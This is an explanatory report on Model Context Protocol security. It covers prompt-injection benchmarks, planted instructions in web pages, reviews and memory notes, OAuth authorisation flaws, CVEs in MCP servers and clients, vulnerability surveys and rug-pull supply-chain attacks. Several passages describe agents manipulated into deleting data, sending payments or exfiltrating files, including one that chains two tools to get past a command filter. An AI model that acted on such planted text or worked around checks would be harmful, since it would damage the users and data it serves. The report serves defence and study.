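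The MCP Security Bench benchmark covers 12 types of attack. Shen and colleagues report that these include attacks through tool names and preference manipulation as well as injected instructions. An overall score from such a benchmark therefore combines results for dishonest servers with results for honest servers that return hostile data. Someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a public inbox needs a separate result for attacks in returned data.

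Tests also need to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without hostile text. An agent that ignored every request in a support ticket would score well for resistance but be useless for handling tickets.

### False answers, unwanted actions and stored instructions

Causing damage requires fewer conditions than stealing data. To corrupt an answer, an attacker only has to get text in front of the model. For example, a sentence planted in a product review could lead an agent to recommend the wrong supplier. In that case the agent makes no suspicious tool call, so the user gets no approval prompt that might reveal the attack.

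If the agent also has a tool that changes something, the attacker can do further harm even without a way to send data out. The Atlassian demonstration included altered records as well as stolen ones. Gaire and colleagues give the example of a malicious document in a company's knowledge base that leads the model to treat an unauthorized database deletion as permitted. A false record can do more harm than a deletion, because people may rely on it for months before anyone notices. Shen and colleagues also list attacks that trap an agent in a loop and run up costs.

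Attackers have begun to try this on the open web. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. The finding does not show how many agents have paid. An agent without a payment tool could not follow the hidden instructions.

Instructions that an agent saves in its memory can outlast the conversation that introduced them. Many hosts let an agent keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferences or project details, and load them into the context later. If planted text gets the agent to save an instruction as a note, the instruction returns in later conversations even if the agent never reopens the original page. Gaire and colleagues describe this as contamination that persists across tools, sessions and agents, for instance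 through files that several agents share. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, lists poisoned memory as one of four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams revealed within ten days in July 2026.

Hostile instructions are harder to recognise in saved notes than on a web page. The model may have rewritten the attacker's words in its own style, and unless the host records where each note came from, the note looks like something the user once asked for. The harmful action may come weeks later, in a conversation with no untrusted content in it.

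Memory can also defeat a rule that keeps the three conditions apart. Suppose a company lets its agent read the public web in one conversation and handle confidential files and email in another. Neither conversation meets all three conditions. But if the agent saves a planted instruction during the first and loads it during the second, the second conversation combines the attacker's text with confidential files and a way to send them out. Deleting the original web page would not remove the saved instruction, so someone has to find it, along with any copies that other agents have made.

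## Permissions, tokens and consent

A remote calendar server may hold the appointments of thousands of people. When an agent requests Thursday's events, the server must check who the agent is acting for (authentication) and what that person has allowed the agent to do (authorisation). MCP relies on OAuth, a web standard that lets one program use a person's account at another service without receiving their password.

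Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, and a server that gives access to nothing private may not need it. Remote servers that support it should follow the OAuth rules. Local servers that communicate over stdio should read credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), found that many MCP set-ups kept long-term API keys, fixed strings that work like passwords, in plain-text files on the user's machine. Often every account on the computer could read these files.

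### Signing in, step by step

Suppose a user connects a remote calendar server to a desktop application for the first time:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of its sign-in details.
2. The client fetches those details, which name an authorisation server. This is the program that signs users in and issues access tokens. The calendar company can run it or leave it to a separate identity service.
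3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server and identifies itself with a client ID.
4. The user signs in, sees which application wants access and to what, and agrees. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

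The code in step 4 goes to a redirect address, and an attacker who receives it there may be able to exchange it for a token. The authorisation server must therefore accept only redirect addresses that the client has registered. A second safeguard, called PKCE, ties the code to the program that began the sign-in. Before opening the browser, the client generates a secret and sends the authorisation server only a scrambled form of it. In step 5 the client must present the secret itself, so an attacker can't use a stolen code without it.

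A token's permissions are called scopes. A calendar server might have one scope for reading events and another for changing them. Clients should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. If the user later asks an agent with only the read scope to cancel a meeting, the server should refuse the call and name the missing scope. The client can then send the user back to the authorisation server to approve it.

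The MCP server must also check a token's audience, the service for which the authorisation server issued it. Suppose the user has also connected a recipe server that has a dishonest operator and uses the same identity service as the calendar server. Without this check, the operator could present the token it receives to the calendar server. The client must therefore name the intended server when it requests a token, and every MCP server must reject tokens meant for another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this depends on the authorisation server supporting audience labels.

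### Five failures and the rules against them

*Security Best Practices*, the Model Context Protocol's official developer guidance, describes several ways these arrangements fail. The most intricate involves a proxy, an MCP server that connects many AI applications to one outside service, such as a file store. The service treats the proxy as a single client. Once a user has approved the proxy, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser and skip its consent page the next time.

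An attacker can exploit this by registering a program with the proxy and sending the user a sign-in link. When the user clicks it, the outside service skips its consent screen because the cookie is present. The proxy then sends a code to the attacker's redirect address, and the attacker exchanges it for access to the user's files. The proxy is a confused deputy, because it uses the user's earlier approval on the attacker's behalf. To prevent this, a proxy must itself get the user's consent for each client before forwarding the user to the outside service. Its consent page must show the client's name, the scopes and the redirect address.

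Proxies can also create security risks through token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking its audience (the service it was issued for) and forwards it to another service. Clients may then bypass limits and monitoring that depend on that check. The other service's logs may show the wrong source for requests, and someone with a stolen token can use the MCP server to extract data. MCP servers must accept only tokens issued for them. To call another service, they must use a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

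Step 2 of the sign-in creates a different weakness, called server-side request forgery, because the client fetches addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server can supply an address inside the client's network. If the client runs on a cloud machine, that could be the address from which the machine gets its cloud credentials, and error messages might reveal details to the attacker. Clients that run on servers must take this risk into account, but the specific measures, such as refusing private network addresses, are only recommended.

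Session hijacking affects servers that still use the sessions removed in July 2026. If a server treats the session identifier as proof of identity, anyone who obtains or guesses it can make calls as the user. If several machines share a message queue, an attacker with the identifier may also be able to use the queue to send the user's client a false message. Servers that use authorisation must verify every request and must not use sessions for authentication. They should also tie each session to a user ID taken from the token.

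Overly broad scopes make a stolen token more damaging. If a server advertises all its scopes and the client requests them all, one token can give access to every file and database behind the server. Revoking that token also interrupts everything else the user does on the server. The guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions and requesting others when a task needs them. A rule in the specification can undermine this advice, because it tells clients they should request the server's whole published list of scopes when the server does not specify which ones a request needs. That list is supposed to be minimal, but the guidance identifies publishing every possible scope as a common mistake.

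### How the rules developed

MCP began with no authorisation rules, because developers first used it mainly for local servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the changes since then:

| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
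|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework; developers choose their own methods |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 and PKCE for remote servers; automatic registration of clients recommended |
| June 2025 | Servers must publish which authorisation server they use and check each token's audience |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become the preferred form of registration |
| July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer when a sign-in response names one; automatic registration enters retirement |

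The November 2025 update also lets an organisation authorise connections in place of individual employees, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026).

Authorisation remains optional in the July version of MCP, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that this version mandates OAuth 2.1. Dhamsania suspects that many servers from MCP's first year still follow outdated assumptions, which is plausible, though he gives no count.

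### The authorisation changes of July 2026

The issuer check protects against mix-up attacks. As the identity company Duende Software (2026) explains, these are possible when a client uses several authorisation servers and an attacker controls one of them. This is unusual for an ordinary web application but normal for an AI application, whose users connect whatever servers they like. The attacker tricks the client into sending them a code that a legitimate authorisation server issued. PKCE may not help, because the client can send the attacker the PKCE secret along with the code.

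Under the new rule, the client records which authorisation server it expects to answer before it opens the browser. If the reply contains an issuer identifier, the client must check it against that record before sending the authorisation code anywhere. Including the identifier is only recommended, so the protection is incomplete. If a server neither includes it nor advertises support for it, the client continues without the check. A future version will probably make the identifier compulsory.

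The second change, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog, requires a client to store its own credentials under the name of the authorisation server that issued them and not use them with any other. If an MCP server switches to a different authorisation server, the client must register again. Otherwise it could send one company's secret to another.

The third change replaces dynamic client registration, in which a program sends an authorisation server its name and redirect address and immediately receives a client ID. This method suits MCP because clients and servers often have no earlier relationship. But if the authorisation server doesn't check who is registering, an attacker can register a malicious program under a familiar name and have authorisation codes sent to an address they choose.

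When an application uses a client metadata document, its client ID is the web address of that document. The developer lists the application's name and redirect addresses there, and the authorisation server fetches the document and checks the redirect address in the request against those listed. An attacker cannot add a redirect address to a document on somebody else's website.

The attacker can still publish a document on their own website, so the user or the authorisation server has to notice the unfamiliar domain. Desktop applications remain harder to protect because they usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address on the user's machine, where another program can pose as the genuine one. Authorisation servers must therefore show the host name of the redirect address, and should add a warning when it points only to the local machine. Fetching documents from addresses that strangers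 supply also exposes authorisation servers to the request forgery described above.

Dynamic registration still works for older systems, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers plan to remove it in a future version, after a retirement period of at least twelve months.

### Whether the redesign moves security to developers

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July version "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". His main example is the handle, an identifier like the basket number in the earlier shopping example. If an attacker plants or reads a handle through prompt injection, Kale calls that handle "a valid credential". Backslash Security, a company that also analysed the redesign, considers handles worse than the old session tokens, which it says were stored in the server's memory.

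For servers that use OAuth, the specification requires the client to send a token with every HTTP request and the server to validate it. A stranger who learns a basket number therefore still needs a token, which contradicts the claim about credentials. The old sessions were not supposed to prove identity either. The client also held a copy of the session identifier, although the model did not normally see it.

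A valid token only shows that the caller has an account. If a developer forgets the recommended check that the caller owns the basket, any signed-in user may be able to access every basket. Kale is right that developers are responsible for this check, but he overstates how much has changed, because servers have had to validate tokens themselves since June 2025.

The internet company Akamai examined the new version before its release and raised further warnings, summarised by SC Media. One is that a request could name a harmless tool in its header but call another in its body, and so get past a gateway that reads only headers. The Model Context Protocol specification now defines an error for this mismatch, but it helps only if the server compares the header with the body.

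Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* welcomes the changes but argues that they strengthen only how a client authenticates to a server, leaving agent identity, per-request authorisation, delegation and audit records outside the specification. The claim about per-request authorisation goes too far, because servers must check a token on every call and can refuse one whose scopes are too narrow. The specification does, however, leave each server to decide which records a particular user may see.

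### How many servers require authentication

Three studies counted servers that let anyone use or list their tools without a credential: the work by Zhou and colleagues, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026).

| Study | Where the servers came from | Servers | Open without a credential |
|---|---|---|---|
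| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | Two search engines for internet-connected devices | 7,973 | 3,233 (40.6%) |
| Padilla, July 2026 | Eleven sources, including registries and code sites | 464 | 106 (22.8%) |
| Sohail, data from June 2025 | Two public registries | 76 | 7 (9.2%) |

The differences probably reflect where the researchers looked. Device search engines also find abandoned experiments, while registries list servers meant for others to use. Hosting matters too, as 53 of the 56 servers that Sohail reached on Smithery, a platform that puts a sign-in in front of the servers it hosts, required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 reached elsewhere. The sample is small, though, and careful developers may prefer such platforms.

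Padilla's main figure is much higher, with 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested in depth lacking OAuth. In his discussion, he calls these servers unauthenticated, but some required an API key or a fixed token. A fixed token can be adequate for a single user, although Padilla found some that were predictable or even empty.

An open server is not necessarily dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found mostly tests and demonstrations. But one let anyone query more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

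OAuth does not guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one. On 114, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. An attacker could then send a user a genuine sign-in link, receive the authorisation code once the user approved, and take over the user's MCP session. The authorisation servers of 81 did not properly enforce PKCE, and 72 did not show the user where the code would go. The team obtained nine CVEs (public catalogue numbers for known software vulnerabilities), seven of them for open registration.

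These 119 servers do not represent all servers with OAuth. The researchers started from 2,428, kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then dropped those they could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls. This selection favoured servers with the riskiest form of registration and left out many that were probably better protected.

None of the three studies shows how many servers follow the current rules, because even Padilla's last scan, on 24 July 2026, took place four days before the new version came out.

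### What a valid token cannot prevent

In the GitHub demonstration of May 2025, the agent never exceeded its permissions. The security company Wallarm writes that "no credential was stolen".

A token records what the user allowed at sign-in, but not why the agent is making a particular call. The server therefore cannot distinguish a call the user requested from one caused by an instruction that a stranger planted in a bug report.

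Narrow scopes limit the damage an attack can do. An agent with read-only access to a calendar cannot cancel meetings, even if a hostile invitation contains instructions to do so. But if the user has also connected an email server, the agent can use one valid token to read the calendar and another to email its contents to an attacker, and both actions are permitted.

Requesting scopes one at a time gives the user another chance to notice an attack. A manipulated agent that tries to delete something may trigger a consent page for a permission the user has not yet granted. The page shows the application and the permission but not the planted text that led to the request, so a user in the middle of a task may mistake it for a normal step and approve. Short-lived tokens don't help against this kind of attack, because the client can obtain a new one while the agent is still following the attacker's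 instructions.

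## Ordinary software flaws in MCP servers and clients

An MCP server can have the same bugs as any other program. Command injection, path traversal and missing authentication recur in the published cases. In command injection, input meant as data ends up in a command that the computer runs. In path traversal, a file path leads outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. Preventing all three is part of conventional cybersecurity, which protects against software and network weaknesses that are not specific to AI.

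*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 CVE records, some of which used "MCP" to mean something else, and confirmed 24 as genuine MCP vulnerabilities by February 2026. Most of the 24 were rated critical or high, and most involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's machine. They affected clients and SDKs as well as servers. The total has since grown a good deal. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports that its automated method found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 67 servers, and all of these vulnerabilities now have CVE numbers.

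### Why a familiar flaw does more harm behind an agent

Suppose a local tool for reading files has a path traversal flaw. If only the computer's owner uses the tool, they gain nothing from the flaw because they can already open those files. But if a model chooses the path, a stranger whose text the model reads can influence that choice, and the flaw may expose files the stranger could not otherwise open.

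The input format in a tool description offers little protection. The calendar example requires the date to be a string, which a hostile file path also is. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) showed that in six agent frameworks, a model could pass an attacker's text to a tool as arguments just by repeating it. The paper found that many tools relied on the model to check their arguments, and it concluded that a tool should treat every argument as potentially hostile.

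Servers also tend to have more authority than any single request needs. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-in-SoS* that a server may be able to reach local files, passwords and a company's internal services. Because an agent decides during the task which tools to call and in what order, a small flaw in one tool can help an attacker reach another.

*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with two tools, one that writes files and one that runs commands but refuses any that contain a forbidden word. The second tool checks only the command, so an agent can put the forbidden operation in a file with the first tool and run that file with the second. A conventional code scanner would not detect the connection because neither tool's code calls the other's. The researchers tested 20 reports of such chains and confirmed 19. The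 last step did not cause the harm by itself in any of the 19.

### mcp-remote: a server attacks the client

Some AI applications can only start local servers. The program mcp-remote runs on the user's machine and connects these applications to remote servers. JFrog, a software security company, found a command injection flaw in mcp-remote, CVE-2025-6514, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale.

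A sign-in flaw in mcp-remote let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer, which a remote server normally cannot do. The program trusted the sign-in page address that the server supplied, and a malicious address could trigger a command.

The flaw affects mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, according to the GCVE (2025) database, and its copy of GitHub's advisory lists 0.1.16 as the fixed version. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no exploitation on 9 July 2025, the day of publication, so it is weak evidence about what happened afterwards.

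### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is the program most developers use to track changes to code. Anthropic's official MCP server for it, mcp-server-git, is a reference implementation, which other developers may copy. The security company Cyata found three flaws in it, and the advisories appeared on 17 December 2025:

- CVE-2025-68143: A tool for creating repositories accepted any location that the server could reach. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists versions before 2025.9.25 as affected. The maintainers removed the tool, because the server is meant to work only on existing repositories.
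- CVE-2025-68144: Two tools passed their arguments to Git unchecked, and Git could interpret an argument as an option that overwrites a file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) lists versions before 2025.12.18. The server now rejects arguments that look like options.
- CVE-2025-68145: A user could start the server with a setting that confined it to one repository, but the server did not check later calls against that setting. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) also lists versions before 2025.12.18. The server now works out where each path really leads before it acts.

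The last of these affected the users who had been careful enough to restrict the server.

Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker could exploit the flaws through prompt injection, without access to the user's machine. The attacker could delete files or bring their contents into the model's context, but would have needed another tool to send those contents out. Cyata stresses that the flaws worked in any configuration. This is true of deleting and reading files, but the code execution in the title also required a second server that writes files.

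The severity scores vary with the source and the version of the CVSS scale. The Hacker News (2026) lists the argument flaw at 8.1 and the path-checking flaw at 7.1 under CVSS 3, both high, but at 6.4 and 6.3 under CVSS 4, both medium. Intruder, a vulnerability-monitoring service, lists the argument flaw at 7.1 under CVSS 3. A company that patches only flaws above a fixed score could therefore treat the same flaw as urgent or routine, depending on which score it uses.

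In September, Anthropic accepted reports of three flaws in its Git MCP server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*. Going by the version numbers, it fixed one flaw that month and the other two in December.

### Settings files and unguarded addresses

A host that starts local servers usually keeps a settings file listing the command for each one. Anyone who can change that file can choose what the host runs.

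Cursor, the code editor from the tool-poisoning experiments, asked for approval before its agent edited an existing MCP settings file, but not before the agent created a new one. If a project had no such file, hostile text that the agent read could lead it to create one, and Cursor would then run the command inside. This flaw, CVE-2025-54135, affects versions below 1.3.9, the release in which Cursor fixed it.

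OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports a similar flaw in Windsurf, another AI code editor, as CVE-2026-30615. OX rates it critical, and its list of affected products showed no patch. The company, which sells software security products, says the attack needs no user interaction. But by its own account, the user first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. The user gets no chance to see or refuse the change to the settings file.

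The flaw in nginx-ui, CVE-2026-33032, is simpler, and attackers can exploit it without a model. nginx-ui is a web page for administering the nginx web server, and its MCP feature accepted requests at two addresses. One required a login, but the other checked only whether the sender's network address was on an approved list. That list was empty by default, and nginx-ui treated an empty list as approving everyone. An outsider could therefore use the same tools as an administrator and change how the web server handled its traffic. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, and security researchers reported in April 2026 that attackers were exploiting it.

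Other servers on the open internet have similar problems. Padilla, cited in the previous section, tested 414 servers in depth and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and ways to make a server request a cloud machine's credentials. He also counted 687 tools that offered command execution without any access control.

### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, OX Security said that MCP itself, not just individual products, had a "critical, systemic vulnerability". The claim concerned the stdio transport, through which an application starts a local server.

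To open a stdio connection, the official SDKs start a server by running whatever command the application gives them. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the command has run. An application that lets outsiders set the command therefore gives them control of the machine it runs on. OX Security ran commands this way on six live commercial platforms. One was Letta AI, a service for building agents, whose web page offered only remote connections but whose backend also accepted stdio ones.

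Langflow, the IBM-owned application that Huang and colleagues included in their comparison, was more exposed. OX found 915 installations reachable from the internet. A visitor could obtain a session token without logging in and then submit a server configuration containing a command. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026 and got a direct acknowledgement on 18 March.

OX argues that the flaw should be fixed in the SDK because developers inherit the danger from it without warning. It suggested two changes to Anthropic. Developers could define the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only among those. Alternatively, the SDK could refuse arbitrary commands unless the developer turned on a setting whose name made the risk clear. OX believes either change would have protected millions of users at once.

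Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the company issued no statement, and its only word on the record is "expected". OX paraphrases the rest of Anthropic's argument, which is that the way stdio runs commands is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking what users enter. The protocol's documents are consistent with this position. Under the stdio specification, the client starts the server as a process, so the function is meant to run commands. The official *Security Best Practices* guidance also requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the user the full command and get approval first.

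Anthropic's position is sound for a desktop application, where the user chooses the command, owns the machine, and could have typed the same command into a terminal. It doesn't hold for an online service, where a stranger enters the command and it runs on someone else's machine. The SDK has no way to detect which case applies, but the service's developer knows, which is a good reason to hold the developer responsible. Still, so many developers made the same mistake that a safer default seems worthwhile, even if the function works as designed.

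OX overstates how much its proposals would achieve. Its own research includes a counterexample, the platform Flowise, which already allowed only certain commands and stripped out special characters. OX bypassed these protections in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. A list of permitted commands works only if it also specifies which arguments are allowed. The warning setting would alert developers who hadn't thought about the risk, but any product that lets users add their own servers would have to switch it on. Changes to an SDK protect an application only after its developers install the new version.

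Whether the behaviour is a "design flaw" or "expected behaviour" determines who has to act. If the SDK is at fault, its maintainers can issue one fix, and every product built on it counts as vulnerable in the meantime. OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances depends on this reading, though OX puts the number of publicly accessible servers at just over 7,000. If the behaviour is expected, only products that expose the command to outsiders are flawed, and each needs its own CVE and patch.

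Under the second reading, which has prevailed so far, repairs depend on many separate teams. OX's table lists ten affected products and nine CVE numbers, because two products share one. It marks three products as patched: LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT. SecurityWeek wrote that the research had led to patches for more than ten serious vulnerabilities, but the table doesn't support that. Operators of an unpatched product can block outside access to it, refuse server settings that come from users, and confine the program to limit what a successful attack can reach.

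### How common the flaws are

Estimates of the share of MCP servers with security problems run from 7% to 97%. Three surveys show how such different figures arise.

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers in March 2025 and reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2%. In the June 2025 version, they ran SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner, on only the 583 projects with at least ten GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. The most common problem was exposed credentials, at 3.6%. The study's other well-known figure, tool poisoning in 5.5% of servers, comes from a random sample of 83 projects, so it represents only four or five servers.

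Kumar and colleagues found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 servers, or 86%. They downloaded Python projects with more than 100 stars in January 2026 and ran two code analysers on them, with a third tool on some. For one analyser, they wrote 54 queries with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and revised them until they ran without errors, which doesn't show that the queries find real flaws. The tools produced 15,962 findings, of which 30.4% were for missing authorisation and 15.3% for missing authentication. Many of these may be harmless, since a local server that connects only to its owner's application often doesn't need a login. The 86% is therefore best read as the share of servers that need further checking.

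The widely repeated figure of 253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers comes from Ananto and colleagues, who ran the servers' code rather than only reading it. Their system, ToFu, uses each tool's description to work out what its inputs mean, then sends it large numbers of hostile values. For example, if the description says the tool stays within a folder, ToFu checks whether it ever opens a file outside that folder. A language model helps select the checks and the starting inputs but does not decide whether a tool has failed.

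ToFu reported 508 candidates. The researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected 103 as not vulnerable and removed 152 duplicates, which left the 253. The 118 affected servers were 43% of the 273 tested. Most of the flaws were of the milder kinds:

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Reflected output: the tool returns hostile text without making it safe | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Log injection: an input can forge entries in the program's records | 58 |
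| Server-side request forgery | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Temporary file left behind | 1 |

The flaws in the first and third rows account for 68% of the total and don't usually give an attacker control of a machine. The 64 path traversals are more worrying. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' computer, and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it.

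The researchers selected the 273 servers from a catalogue of 13,875 records by dropping unpopular projects, those in languages other than Python and JavaScript, and those that would not run. Servers that needed an account with an outside service often would not run or could be tested only in part. These servers are the most likely to hold valuable credentials, and the 43% figure is weak evidence about them.

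### Why the rates differ

Different samples explain part of the gap, but the same study shows how much depends on the method alone. Ananto and colleagues ran five other tools on the same 273 servers:

| Tool | What it looks for | Servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anything a language model judges unsafe in a tool | 119 |
| ToFu | Hostile inputs that a running tool accepts, checked by hand | 118 |
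| CodeQL | Risky patterns in the code | 95 |
| ToolFuzz | Errors an agent meets when using the tool | 92 |
| VIPER-MCP | Routes from an input to a dangerous operation | 48 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | Suspicious descriptions, and code that does not match them | 46 |

VIPER-MCP also uses an agent to try to exploit the flaws it flags. The agent succeeded on 11 servers, so counts for the same software range from 11 to 119. Claude Sonnet 5 and ToFu had only 71 flagged servers in common, even though their totals were almost the same.

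Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a flaw. One server in the set runs AppleScript, a language for automating Macs. VIPER-MCP's agent used it to read a system file and recorded this as a successful exploit. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts is the tool's stated purpose. Either way, such a tool is dangerous for a user whose agent also reads email from strangers.

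Testing tools that run the software also miss flaws in code they cannot reach. On a Google Workspace server, CodeQL raised 59 alerts and ToFu raised none, but only one of the server's tools worked without a Google account. Of the servers that other tools flagged and ToFu did not, about 63% failed to start, hung, or rejected every input before reaching the relevant code. Results also varied across identical runs. Three runs produced between 427 and 436 candidates each, but only 342 candidates appeared in all three.

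Scanners that only read code, by contrast, raise many false alarms. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct servers, and they report that existing scanners label 96.89% of servers risky. When they checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also often disagreed.

Language models don't remove the problem. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent running Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in about 19,000 servers. A second agent using the same model removed obvious errors and kept just over 15,000. A third agent, running Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a random 2,287 of these and agreed with only 438, or 19%.

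Zha and colleagues did much better by combining a language model with fixed checks on the code. Their system produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers. They tested 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and reproduced the claimed effect in 124 (83%). The full set of reports has not been confirmed, and because one server can produce many reports, the total can't be used to calculate what share of servers has a flaw.

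ToFu's 43% is the most useful of the three survey rates because people checked each flaw it counts. But it applies only to fairly popular open-source servers that need little setup, and it includes many minor flaws. None of the surveys measures how often attackers exploit these flaws.

A user can't avoid the problem by choosing well-known servers. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared 9,695 servers and found that popularity, recent activity and verification badges were not reliable signs of security. Verified servers had nearly as many issues on average as unverified ones. The analysis uses the company's earlier automated findings, so some of these issues may be false alarms. Checking the installed version against published advisories is more dependable, although it reveals only flaws already reported.

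## Registries, updates and servers that change after approval

Checking a server's version against published advisories helps only if users know which version is running and who wrote it, and they often don't. Several parties handle a server before it reaches a user, and whoever controls it can change it after the user has approved it.

### From the author to the user

Each step between the developer and the running server relies on trust:

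| Step | What happens | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer uploads a package to a registry such as npm, or runs the server at a web address | That nobody else controls the developer's account |
| Listing | An MCP registry or marketplace publishes the server's name, a short description and a link | That the link leads to the server described |
| Installation | The user adds the package or address to the host's settings | That this is the right server among several with similar names |
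| Approval | The user accepts the server, sometimes after looking at its tools | That the code does what the descriptions say |
| Update | The host downloads a newer version, or the operator changes a remote server | That the people in control are still honest and careful |

The official MCP Registry only lists servers. Each server has a name such as `io.github.username/server` or `com.example/server`, and only the owner of that GitHub account or web domain can publish under it. Model Context Protocol's registry documentation describes a second check for npm packages, which must contain the server's registry name. This prevents publishers from listing someone else's package as their own.

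Neither check examines what the code does. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that reuse its data, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The maintainers say in their moderation policy that they will remove malware, but they warn users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" (Model Context Protocol).

The identity checks have also had flaws. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) describes one affecting container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If the site storing an image refused the registry's request because it had received too many requests, the registry skipped the ownership check and accepted the listing, so a publisher could claim someone else's image. The maintainers rated the severity low.

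### How a rug pull works

In a rug pull, a harmless server starts behaving harmfully after a user has approved it. This is possible because approval usually applies to a name or address in the host's settings, while the code and tool descriptions behind it can change.

A local server can change through an ordinary update. Many settings files start a server with `npx`, a command that downloads and runs npm packages. Li and Gao (2025) point out in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* that if the settings specify the "latest" version, the command fetches the newest release each time it runs. Restarting the host can therefore install code that the user never approved.

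A remote server can change without any update on the user's machine. Any server, local or remote, can also send new tool descriptions the next time the client asks for its tool list, so a server that was harmless when the user checked it can later carry out tool poisoning.

An attacker who steals the original developer's password or takes over an abandoned account inherits the approvals that users gave earlier.

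### The postmark-mcp case

The best-known rug pull took place in September 2025. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, offered an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm. On 15 September a user called "phanpak" uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp.

According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 appeared on 17 September with one added line of code, which sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an address the developer controlled. The copies could include password resets, invoices and confidential documents.

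In this attack, the server added the extra recipient after receiving the agent's request, so an approval prompt would have shown the right address. The attack did not manipulate the model, and the agent then received a normal confirmation that the email had been sent.

Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed. Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. It was gone by 25 September, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025). On 26 September OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published a warning as *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

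Deleting the package did not stop installed copies, which would keep forwarding email until users removed them. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and advised users to uninstall it, check their email logs, and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen a day. Koi reached these estimates by multiplying assumptions, and some people may have downloaded the server without sending email through it.

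In Snyk's timeline, the harmful version of the package came only two days after the first, although Koi also presents the case as a warning about tools that behave well for months and then turn malicious. The package gained trust mainly by using Postmark's name, so the case combined impersonation with a rug pull.

Choosing the genuine publisher would have prevented this attack, but a genuine publisher's package can also be malicious. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) listed as malicious three versions of the MCP server package from Postman, which makes software for testing APIs. The record links them to Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages.

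### How often registry entries change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) measured changes across the whole official registry. The study, released in September, used an August snapshot of 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan compared each version with the next, looking for changes in the description, the packages and the addresses of remote servers.

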